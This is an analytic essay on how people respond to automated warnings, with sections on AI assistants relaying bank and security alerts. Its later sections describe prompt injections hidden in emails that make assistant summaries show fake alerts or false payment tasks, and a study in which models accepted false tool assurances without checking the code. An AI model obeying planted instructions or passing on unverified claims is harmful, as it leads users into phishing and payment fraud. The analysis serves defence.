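Making a check quicker doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct, using either the source document alone or one of two tools that found supporting information. Those with tools worked faster and reported a lower workload, but they were no more accurate. The main benefit of a quicker check may be that more people bother to make it, but the experiment could not measure this because everyone in it had to check.

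The effects of time pressure are inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues found that a time limit had only a small effect on pathologists, and they describe earlier results as ambiguous. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit affected how well people did, but faulty advice reduced accuracy with or without it. Urgent wording in an alert may therefore do more harm by convincing people that acting is worthwhile than by rushing them.

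Confidence in one's own judgement has a clearer effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people tended to favour automation when they trusted it more than themselves. In the first missile experiment, participants who stuck to their answers after the robot disagreed had initially been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who switched. Confidence protects people only if it matches their accuracy. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports some evidence that it does. People who had judged a pair of faces before seeing the AI's advice were more confident when they rightly rejected it than when they made an error. But when they rightly changed their minds, they were no more confident than when they were wrong.

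Expertise reduced deference among the radiologists and pathologists in the hospital experiments, but Jovchevski and colleagues note that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This may be because radiologists who have read thousands of mammograms are better at recognising a wrong suggestion, while pilots who have flown thousands of uneventful hours have learned that the automation rarely misses anything. Someone who has used an AI assistant for years will have often seen it work reliably, but may know no more about bank fraud than when they started.

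Personality seems to matter less than these factors. In each of Skitka's scenarios, a different trait weakly predicted a preference for the computer, which suggests that these links were due to chance. Shaw and Nave found that people were more likely to accept faulty advice if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

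### What each cause predicts for a bank alert

Suppose an assistant reports that a user's bank account is compromised, but the bank's app would show that it is fine. If the user defers in order to save effort, they will check the app when it opens with one tap but not when they have to reset a password first. They will also check more often when they have more money in the account.

If the cause is attention, the same user might check on a quiet Sunday but not on a Monday morning with forty emails to read. They will also check less after months without trouble, even if the app is just as easy to open. Reminding them that a check takes only two minutes won't help much if they never think of checking when the alert arrives. Showing the account's recent sign-ins beside the alert should help whether the cause is effort or attention.

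An easier way to check would do less for someone who believes the assistant knows better. They could see that nobody has signed in to their bank account and decide the assistant must have detected something the bank missed. They would become more careful after catching the assistant in a mistake.

If people stop checking alerts because they feel they share responsibility with the system, they should defer less when managing their own savings than when managing an employer's account, where they can blame the system afterwards. Customers who expect the bank to refund any loss may also be less careful.

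Skitka's scenarios also suggest that some users will act just to be safe when the alert calls for action and the app shows nothing wrong. That is sensible if they only freeze a card. Still, judging by the scenarios, most people who act on a false bank alert probably won't have opened the app. Those who open it and still believe the assistant are probably a minority, but the brick game suggests that they could be a large one.

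## How do earlier false alarms change the response to the next alert?

A user whose last three bank alerts were false has good reason to doubt the fourth, while another user may never have known their assistant to be wrong. Past experience affects whether people act on an alert, whether they check it first, and how much they trust that nothing is wrong when the assistant sends no alert.

### False alarms and misses

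In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). On this account, false alarms mainly lower compliance because they show that alerts are often wrong, while misses mainly lower reliance because they show that silence can't be trusted. A user who has had three false bank alerts would probably take the fourth less seriously, but would have no new reason to worry when no alert comes.

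People make these adjustments only partly. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for a signal on a display with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted somewhat to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the information the students were judging, like an alert in an inbox summary.

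*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether the two behaviours are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

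| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a real failure on trials with a true alarm (or the same trials without an aid) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Discrimination (d′) between failures and normal readings | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses had the effects that Meyer's account predicts. Students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid. But they kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, so they overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

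False alarms did wider damage. Students became slow to respond to true alarms, and they still went along with 35% of the false ones. They also tracked the target badly before any alarm sounded. Their average error was 243, compared with no more than 131 for students with a perfect aid or no aid. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they seem to have kept checking it. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole system.

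These figures are rough because each group had only eight students. False alarms also don't always do this much harm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found that student pilots watching for other aircraft did better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each.

People may also react strongly to misses. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of alarms that were wrong rose from 10% to 30%. Trust in silence fell by as much when the share of silences that were wrong rose from 2% to 7%. People were therefore much more sensitive to misses per percentage point, but about equally sensitive to both kinds of error in proportional terms, since the share of wrong alarms tripled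 and the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times.

### Trading misses for false alarms

The makers of an assistant can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, without making the assistant any better at recognising trouble. The earlier bank example had 10,000 events and 100 break-ins, and the assistant flagged 95% of the break-ins and 5% of the harmless events. That gives the assistant a d′ of about 3.3. If its makers keep d′ the same and change only how much evidence it needs before it raises an alert, the results are:

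| Setting | Break-ins flagged | Break-ins missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| Original | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Lenient | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |

The lenient setting catches three more break-ins than the original but produces 495 more false alerts. If users acted on every alert, and lost one hour to each false alert and 20 to each missed break-in, they would lose 439 hours under the strict setting, 595 under the original and 1,030 under the lenient. A company might still choose the lenient setting if it expects more blame for a missed break-in than for a wasted hour.

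This calculation assumes that users respond in the same way however often the assistant is wrong, which is unlikely.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

In experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz showed participants three warnings of an electric shock over three minutes. When the shock never came, the next threat frightened them less. In some experiments, participants could also protect themselves at any point before the shock, and most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning appeared. If people treat bank alerts the same way, their first reaction matters most, and evidence that arrives a minute later may come too late to change it.

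Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had 138 students respond to alarms while working on another task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none. Making the alarms more urgent changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, reported the same pattern.

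Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor policy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, a person can't tell which ones, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching makes sense only if people can tell which alarms are true.

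Matching would be worse for bank alerts, because users lose far more time when they miss a break-in than when they respond to a false alarm. At the original setting, where 16% of alerts are true, a user who acted on a random 16% of them would lose about 2.8 hours per alert, compared with 0.84 for a user who acted on all of them. Matching also defeats the purpose of a lenient setting. Users would act on only 9 of the 100 break-ins with the lenient setting, 15 with the original and 38 with the strict one, even though the strict setting flags the fewest break-ins.

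Later experiments found less matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people doing a simulated control-room job, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When people couldn't check the alarms, most either followed or ignored at least 90% of them, according to Schuler. This all-or-nothing strategy is closer to the threshold rule than matching is. An average response rate can hide it, because if half the people follow every alarm and half follow none, the average is the same as if everyone followed half of the alarms.

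When no more than half of the alarms were true, many people ignored a large number of them. But this cry-wolf effect was much smaller when Manzey and colleagues let people check alarms against other information, even when checking took more effort. People ignored alarms again when they also had another task to do. So a user who can check an alert in their bank's app may keep responding after several false ones, unless they have too much else to do.

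Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. When the share of alarms that were true rose by 10 percentage points, the share people followed without checking rose by about 7 points and the share they checked fell by about 5. Once more than about 70% of alarms were true, people followed alarms without checking more often than they checked them. This is a loose estimate, because only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms.

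### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Real air traffic controllers showed little sign of taking alerts less seriously where false alarms were more common. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data on 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

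That early action is probably a large part of the explanation. A controller is already watching both aircraft on the radar, so the alert often concerns something they know about. They can judge it from the display, much like the participants who could check their alarms. The laboratory students who couldn't check had only the alarm's past accuracy to go on.

Controllers can also see why many false alerts occur. Two aircraft that pass closer than usual may set off an alert without being in danger, but such an alert damages trust less than one with no visible cause. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which gives advice on public hazard warnings, recommends explaining both false alarms and near misses to protect credibility, and notes that the public can find it hard to tell them apart. A bank customer who has just bought a phone will understand an alert about a new device.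 If the assistant reports only that the account is compromised, the same customer may see the alert as a mistake with no explanation.

Ignoring a true alarm also has worse consequences for a controller, who may cause a collision, than for a student, who loses a few points. Under the threshold rule, controllers should therefore respond even when most alerts are false.

The field data also have weaknesses. Comparing five facilities gives only five false-alert rates, and the facilities also differ in traffic and staff. Researchers don't agree on how to count false alerts either. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were a nuisance, but the estimate is based partly on whether controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller ignored could be counted as a nuisance.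 *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African airspace were false, which leaves too few true alerts to show how controllers respond to them.

Doctors override most drug alerts, which shows that experts can dismiss warnings in large numbers outside the laboratory too, though many of those decisions are right. Inbox users are probably in a worse position to judge an alert than doctors or radar operators, since they usually have no patient or radar screen to check it against.

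### What the 70% figure measures

Designers sometimes quote 70% as the reliability an automated aid needs. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

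The 70% figure is the level of reliability at which people with an aid did about as well as people without one. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, applies the figure to trust, stating that people are less likely to question automation they perceive as at least 70% reliable. The regression can't support that claim because it analyzed performance, not trust.

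Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a finer measure of how much each aid helped or hurt. They put the crossing point at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%, based on 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Only two of the 12 studies included results where people did worse with the aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two studies, the data would give no crossing point.

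"Reliability" here also means the share of all events that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. In the bank example, an assistant that never warned of a break-in would get 99% of events right. The original assistant gets about 95% right, far above 70%, even though 84% of its alerts are false. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software easily passed their test when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, but failed when they excluded those pairs. They found no consistent link between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped.

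There is no reason to expect one accuracy threshold to suit every task. As the cockpit aids and drug alerts showed, an aid has to be more accurate to be worth having when people do well without it. A bank alert should be compared with how often users would notice a break-in to their account on their own.

### Browser warnings and repetition

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. When the browser warned that a site might contain malicious software or be trying to steal passwords, users continued to the site about a tenth of the time in Firefox and a quarter of the time in Chrome. Users therefore heeded most of these warnings, which is evidence against the idea that the public ignores them all.

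Users clicked past warnings about a site's encryption certificate much more often, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. These warnings often appear because a harmless site is badly configured, so users may have learned to discount them. The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters as well. The records don't show how many of the warnings were correct, so we can't tell how often clicking past one was a mistake.

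People may respond less to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, even if it is never false. This is called habituation, and it differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people learn that the warnings are often wrong. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes as they saw repeated security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people saw privacy warnings when they installed apps on their own phones, and heeded fewer of them over time.

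A user could therefore stop noticing an assistant's daily "urgent" items even if every one were accurate. Bank alerts may be too rare to have this effect on their own, but users could still overlook them if they look just like reminders about bills and dentist appointments.

### After the first failure

A noticed failure seems to change behaviour more than a success does. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified underwater vessels with an aid that was right 55% of the time in some periods and 95% in others. People slowly increased their use of the aid when it improved, and reduced it by more when it got worse. In a second experiment, people used an aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. In another experiment, Manzey and others varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and also found that failures had more influence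 than good experiences.

This isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose a user starts with no idea how often an assistant's alerts are wrong. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next alert is wrong at

(wrong alerts so far + 1) ÷ (all alerts so far + 2)

After a long run of correct alerts, one false alarm should count for far more than one more correct alert. After 29 correct alerts in a row, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 31. Another correct alert lowers it to 1 in 32, but a false alarm nearly doubles it, to 2 in 32.

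The same rule gives a rough idea of how long trust should take to recover. In the earlier example, a two-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of wasting an hour on a false alert is above 1 in 30. A sensible user would stop checking after 29 correct alerts, start again after a failure, and need about 29 more correct alerts before stopping again. At one alert a month, recovery would take more than two years. Real users may regain trust sooner, and these experiments don't show how long recovery takes when alerts are that rare.

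These effects depend on the user noticing the failure. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen red at the end of every trial that a student got wrong, so students learned of their errors within half a minute. A user who freezes a bank card after a false fraud alert may never learn that nothing was wrong, and may even believe the assistant prevented a theft.

### Rare errors and planted alerts

People will scrutinize an assistant's next mistake less if its record is better. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the alarms from the aid that gave false alarms were true, and students followed 35% of the false ones. In the earlier cockpit task, 94% of the aid's directives were right, and students followed 65% of the wrong ones. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but the 30-point gap is close to the 28 points that Schuler's trend for following alarms without checking would predict.

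With ordinary errors, users would still waste much less time with the more accurate aid, even though they would be nearly twice as likely to follow any particular false alarm. The more accurate aid would produce six false alarms in every 100, and people would follow about four of them. The less accurate one would produce 44, and people would follow about 15.

Making the assistant better at judging genuine events doesn't reduce the number of planted alerts an attacker can send. If people responded to planted alerts as they do to other wrong ones, the attacker's success rate would rise from 35% to 65%. At a loss of 50 hours per success, each planted alert would do 15 more hours of expected damage. That exceeds the 11 or so hours that the better assistant saves on 100 ordinary alerts, not counting the value of its extra true alerts. A more accurate assistant is therefore a clear improvement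 only if it also blocks planted alerts or makes them easier to check.

Users should also keep checking for longer if an attacker might be involved. If a wrong alert could lose a user 50 hours instead of one, a two-minute check would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong alert was above 1 in 1,500. By Laplace's rule, the user would need about 1,500 correct alerts in a row, rather than 29, before it made sense to stop checking. Even that many would be weak evidence if most were bill reminders, or if no attacker had yet attempted an attack.

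## What changes when an assistant passes the warning on?

After a year of accurate summaries, a user has good reason to trust their assistant to report what is in their email. But that record doesn't show whether the bank or a thief wrote the email behind today's alert. Pilots can learn how far to trust a fire warning because the same instrument always produces it. A relayed alert comes from a sender the user may not be able to see, and the assistant chooses how to word it.

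### What relaying removes

Suppose a thief sends the user a fake notice from the bank. A user who opens it might notice that the sender's address is wrong, that the bank has never called them "Dear customer" before, or that the email is in the spam folder. The user sees none of these clues if the assistant reports only that the bank has detected a suspicious login and needs them to confirm their details.

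Genuine notices lose useful details too, such as the device and the time of the sign-in.

The Australian news site Crikey described real examples in *Apple's new AI feature rewords scam messages to make them look more legit* (2025). Apple had added AI features that condense notifications and mark some as priorities. One iPhone user found that his phone had summarised and prioritised a scam email about an income statement he supposedly owed the tax office. Another user posted a summary of a text message that imitated the US Postal Service. Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries may make scams more effective by removing signs of legitimacy, so that all messages look the same. His explanation is plausible, but he had not measured the effect, and the article doesn't identify anyone who lost money.

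An invented example shows how much these clues could matter. Suppose a user who reads their own email acts on 90% of genuine bank notices and 30% of fake ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. If an assistant's summaries make both kinds look the same, the user might act on 90% of each, and their d′ would be zero.

The assistant can compensate by blocking fake notices before the user sees them. In this example, it would have to block at least two-thirds of them to keep the user from acting on more fakes than before, since the user would act on 90% of the remaining third, or 30% of all fakes. If it also blocked 5% of genuine notices by mistake, the user would act on 85.5% of genuine notices instead of 90%.

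An assistant could do better by comparing the sender's address with every earlier email from the same bank, which few people would bother to do. Whether relaying a warning helps or harms the user therefore depends on how much of the user's own judgement it replaces and how well the assistant judges in the user's place.

### What relaying adds

Language models write fluently even when the original is badly written, so their summary of a clumsy scam can read as smoothly as their summary of a polished bank notice. Listing a warning first also makes it seem more urgent.

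An assistant's summary can also look like an endorsement. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes a person who ignores a suspicious email, then asks an assistant to summarise their inbox. The email could then reappear as an urgent item on their to-do list. Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, argues that attackers want the assistant to present their request as its own recommendation.

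A user in this position may count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose they put the chance of a break-in at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, based on the email alone. If the assistant had independent evidence that was three times as likely to appear with a break-in as without one, the odds would rise to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. But if the assistant has only summarised the email, the chance is still 20%.

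Sometimes the assistant has independent evidence, such as unfamiliar card payments. Its alert should then carry more weight than the email. A user who sees only "your account is compromised" cannot tell whether the assistant has such evidence or is only repeating the email.

### Which source do people believe?

A fake bank notice in an inbox summary has several apparent sources. A thief wrote it, it carries the bank's name, and the assistant presents it. Communication researchers call this source layering and study whether people judge a message by its original source or by the nearest messenger.

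In *Conceptualizing Sources in Online News* (2001), Sundar and Nass gave people the same news stories but led them to believe that editors, a computer, other readers or they themselves had selected the stories. People's ratings varied with who had supposedly made the selection. An assistant that selects items for a summary might similarly affect how people judge them, even if it doesn't change the wording.

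In *Source Cues in Online News*, Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011) compared the influence of the website that shows a story with that of the organisation behind it. Readers who were not very involved in a topic judged a story mainly by the website, while more involved readers also considered the organisation. Someone skimming forty emails before work is probably closer to the first group, but an alert about their savings could quickly make them more involved. They may then want to know where the alert came from, but this helps only if the assistant shows them the source.

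There is some evidence that people care about the original source when they can see its name. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey with that finding. The article appeared in Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, and publishers would welcome the result. If the finding also applies to banks, starting a summary with "Your bank reports" would make the alert more credible even if a thief wrote the email.

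When an assistant names the source of a warning, people rarely open that source to check. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The true share could be lower, since people may overstate how often they check. A link to the original email is worth having, but most users may be reassured by seeing it and never open it.

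### The same advice from a person or an algorithm

A user might trust an alert more, or less, simply because it comes from a machine. Experiments comparing human and algorithmic advice have found both effects.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

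Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people identical advice on numerical estimates and forecasts, varying only whether it supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people. People generally moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did.

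The two results may be compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had seen none. The type of task also matters. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective.

Whether someone has broken into an account is an objective question, and most users have probably never caught their assistant getting it wrong. This suggests that users will give the assistant's alerts a lot of weight at first and much less after an obvious mistake.

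These experiments don't quite match a relayed alert, though, because people chose between a human adviser and an algorithm, or got advice from one or the other. A relayed alert comes from both the bank and the assistant. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the gap between advisers described as high and low quality suggests that a trusted messenger might increase an alert's influence by roughly 16 percentage points, although those experiments measured numerical estimates, not decisions to call a bank.

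### When the assistant defers to another tool

An assistant may receive alerts from other software. In a security operations centre, for example, a language model might read the output of several scanning tools before telling a human analyst what needs attention. If the model passes on a tool's mistake, the analyst may accept it.

*Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, tested how language models treat an analysis tool's output when they look for security flaws in code. The researchers used 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program). One function in each pair had a flaw, such as a missing safety check, and the other was the repaired version. The models read the code along with the tool's notes, then judged whether the function was safe. The study covered eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 judgements.

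The researchers made some of the notes false. A false assurance stated that a flawed function contained the check it was missing. A false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked a check it had. In both cases, the model could find the note's mistake by reading the code.

The results for one model, deepseek-chat, show the difference between the two:

| Code and false note | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
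|---|---|---|
| Flawed function, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired function, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss more flaws. False alarms made it more accurate, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its answers, the model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances.

The researchers fixed their hypothesis in advance and repeated the test on seven models they had not used before. False assurances moved these models' verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms moved verdicts 6 points away from "vulnerable". False assurances significantly reduced flaw detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

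Deepseek-chat could catch most false assurances but usually didn't check them, much like the students who ignored accurate gauges on the same screen. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. The similar rates suggest that difficulty isn't the main reason it missed false assurances, although establishing that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that is present.

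In the same test, the model also rejected 45% of the tool's true concerns. An assistant that rejected true alerts at this rate could withhold many of them from its user.

These results suggest that an assistant's silence may be less reliable than it seems. In the earlier bank example, the assistant flagged 95 of 100 break-ins. Suppose 20 of those 95 came with a message falsely stating that the bank had already dealt with the problem. If these messages reduced detection by 19 percentage points, as false assurances did for the two most affected models, the assistant would miss about 9 break-ins instead of 5, and the user would have no alert to question.

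The code contained everything the models needed to refute a false alarm. However, an assistant that can read a user's email but not their bank account can't check a notice that the account was broken into, so it might accept false alarms as easily as false assurances.

Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify did not reliably help. It raised the model's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a gain that could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note made no difference.

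A separate checking step worked better. The model first checked each of the tool's claims against the code, then judged the function using a list of the claims that had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy from 54% to 66% when the tool's assurances were false, without reducing it when its notes were true. For a second model, accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. An assistant handling a bank alert could similarly look up recent sign-ins before writing the summary, and report any conflict between the email and the account.

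### False news with a broadcaster's logo

Relaying an alert can introduce errors even when nobody intends to deceive. In December 2024, some BBC readers received Apple notification summaries falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* recounts what followed. The BBC complained that month, and Apple responded in January by promising an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics wanted Apple to do more, especially since people had also reported inaccurate summaries of stories from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Apple then suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps and put its summaries for other apps in italics.

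Apple's summaries appeared beside the publishers' logos, as if they had come from the publishers' own apps, so readers had reason to blame the BBC for Apple's mistake. With a planted bank alert, readers can make the opposite mistake and trust a thief's message because it seems to come from the assistant. An assistant that clearly separated its own words from the sender's would make both mistakes less likely.

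Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025. AppleInsider noted of an early version in July that news and entertainment was the only category with a warning. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, users who turn the summaries on see a red notice about possible errors, and each summary of a news alert has a footer naming Apple's AI. The writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all his apps but could not recall any since the return. That is encouraging, but readers notice a wrong summary only if they know the real story or look it up.

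In a much larger check of AI answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the project. According to the EBU's summary (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Major inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions.

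The report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in under 25% of the answers from each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, those three must have averaged around 17%. A user who learned from one assistant that named sources are usually right could be badly mistaken to assume the same of another.

Some of the sourcing errors were false claims attributed to real news organisations. An assistant relaying an alert would make the same kind of error if it reported that a bank had locked an account when the bank had said no such thing. A wrong attribution may do more damage than a missing one, because it gives readers a reason to believe the claim and most of them don't open the links.

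These rates can't be used as error rates for inbox alerts. The journalists asked about current affairs, while an inbox assistant usually has the relevant email in front of it. The assistants have also changed since 2025 and were already improving then. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that in the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one.

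An assistant's answer can be correct and still leave out information that readers use to judge it. In July 2026, Luis Jiménez of the EBU's news exchange argued that AI companies come between newsrooms and audiences and make bylines and editorial principles invisible, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). He represents organisations that compete with AI companies for readers, but a bank customer has much the same problem when an assistant relays an alert without showing the sender's address.

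### Planted security warnings

In July 2025, security researchers showed that an attacker could insert their own warning into an AI summary. *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) describes the demonstration by 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. An email contained instructions hidden from its recipient. When the recipient asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to summarise the email, the summary could include a fake security alert urging them to click a link or call a phone number.

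In this attack, a user who went back to the email would find no warning in it. They might realise that something was wrong, or they might conclude that Gemini had detected a threat they could not see, which would be reasonable because people expect security software to do that. Only a check outside both the email and the summary, such as opening the account's own security page, would settle the question.

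The demonstration showed only that the attack was possible. Neither 0DIN nor Google had seen a verified case involving real users, according to Johnivan. Tom's Guide reported that Google had no evidence of the attack outside the demonstration and that some of Google's defences were still to come. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognise such attempts and block phishing links.

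Google now describes a defence that checks messages for threats before Gemini summarises them and leaves out any that contain malicious instructions. On another page, Google says that Gemini also warns the user about the security risk and sometimes declines to answer.

Filtering out a planted alert prevents the user from acting on it, but a filter will sometimes remove a genuine notice from the bank, and the user could then miss a real break-in. The warning is an important part of the defence because it gives the user a reason to check the inbox directly. Its value depends on how often it appears, since people may learn to ignore a warning that is usually false.

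Attackers were already trying something similar by then. Later that month, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, reported malicious instructions for AI assistants inside emails that looked harmless. Barracuda published a more detailed account on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign in which each email targeted both a person and their AI assistant. The person received an attachment that led to malware or the theft of their password. If they overlooked it, instructions to the assistant could make its summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

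Another of Barracuda's examples was an invoice email designed to make an assistant add a false priority task to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who completed the task could send the company's next payment to the attacker. This kind of planted alert does the most damage in the earlier calculation, because the action it recommends carries out the theft.

Barracuda's findings are stronger evidence of a real threat than the Gemini demonstration, because they concern emails that attackers wrote. The findings don't show how often the attacks worked. The company did not give the size of the campaign, and Mascellino reports no confirmed loss. Barracuda also sells protection against such emails, which gives it a reason to publicise the threat.

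It is also unclear how many users would be fooled. Arntz quotes Apollo Raines, who develops an AI code-review tool, as saying that people have learned to distrust email but not their assistants. This fits the experiments on robots and cockpit aids, but Raines offers no measurements. The companies' advice doesn't depend on how many users would be fooled. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and change of supplier details, which would protect a business as long as that person checks with the supplier instead of rereading the summary.

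Asking a second AI system is not a safe substitute for such a check. O'Shea (2025), in *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, describes how his partner received an email warning that malware had infected her device. When he searched Google for information about the email, the AI-generated answer wrongly identified it as legitimate. An assistant and a seemingly independent search engine can make the same mistake if both assess an email by its apparent sender.

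### How to measure the effect of relaying

These cases show that assistants can relay false alerts, but not how many people act on a relayed alert when they would have ignored the original. To find out, researchers would need to show the same alert directly to some people and through an assistant to others.

A good experiment would also separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the wording. One group would see the bank's email in an ordinary inbox. A second would see the assistant quote that email in full, including the sender's address, so any difference between the two groups would come from the assistant's presence. A third would see only the assistant's summary, and comparing it with the second would measure the effect of rewording and lost details. A fourth would receive the summary's text as an ordinary email from the bank's apparent address, which would show whether the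 new wording had the same effect without the assistant's name on it.

Researchers would have to keep the order of messages the same for all four groups, or they could mistake the effect of a high ranking for the effect of the summary. They could then test ranking by moving the alert to the top for half of each group.

Each group would need to receive both genuine and fake alerts, so that researchers could tell whether the summary made people worse at distinguishing the two or only more willing to act on either kind.

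Participants should have money at stake. Researchers could give each of them a small account in a simulated bank, deduct money for needless calls as well as for thefts, and let them keep whatever remained at the end. The bank's app would always show the true state of the account, and researchers would log whether each participant opened the app before acting.

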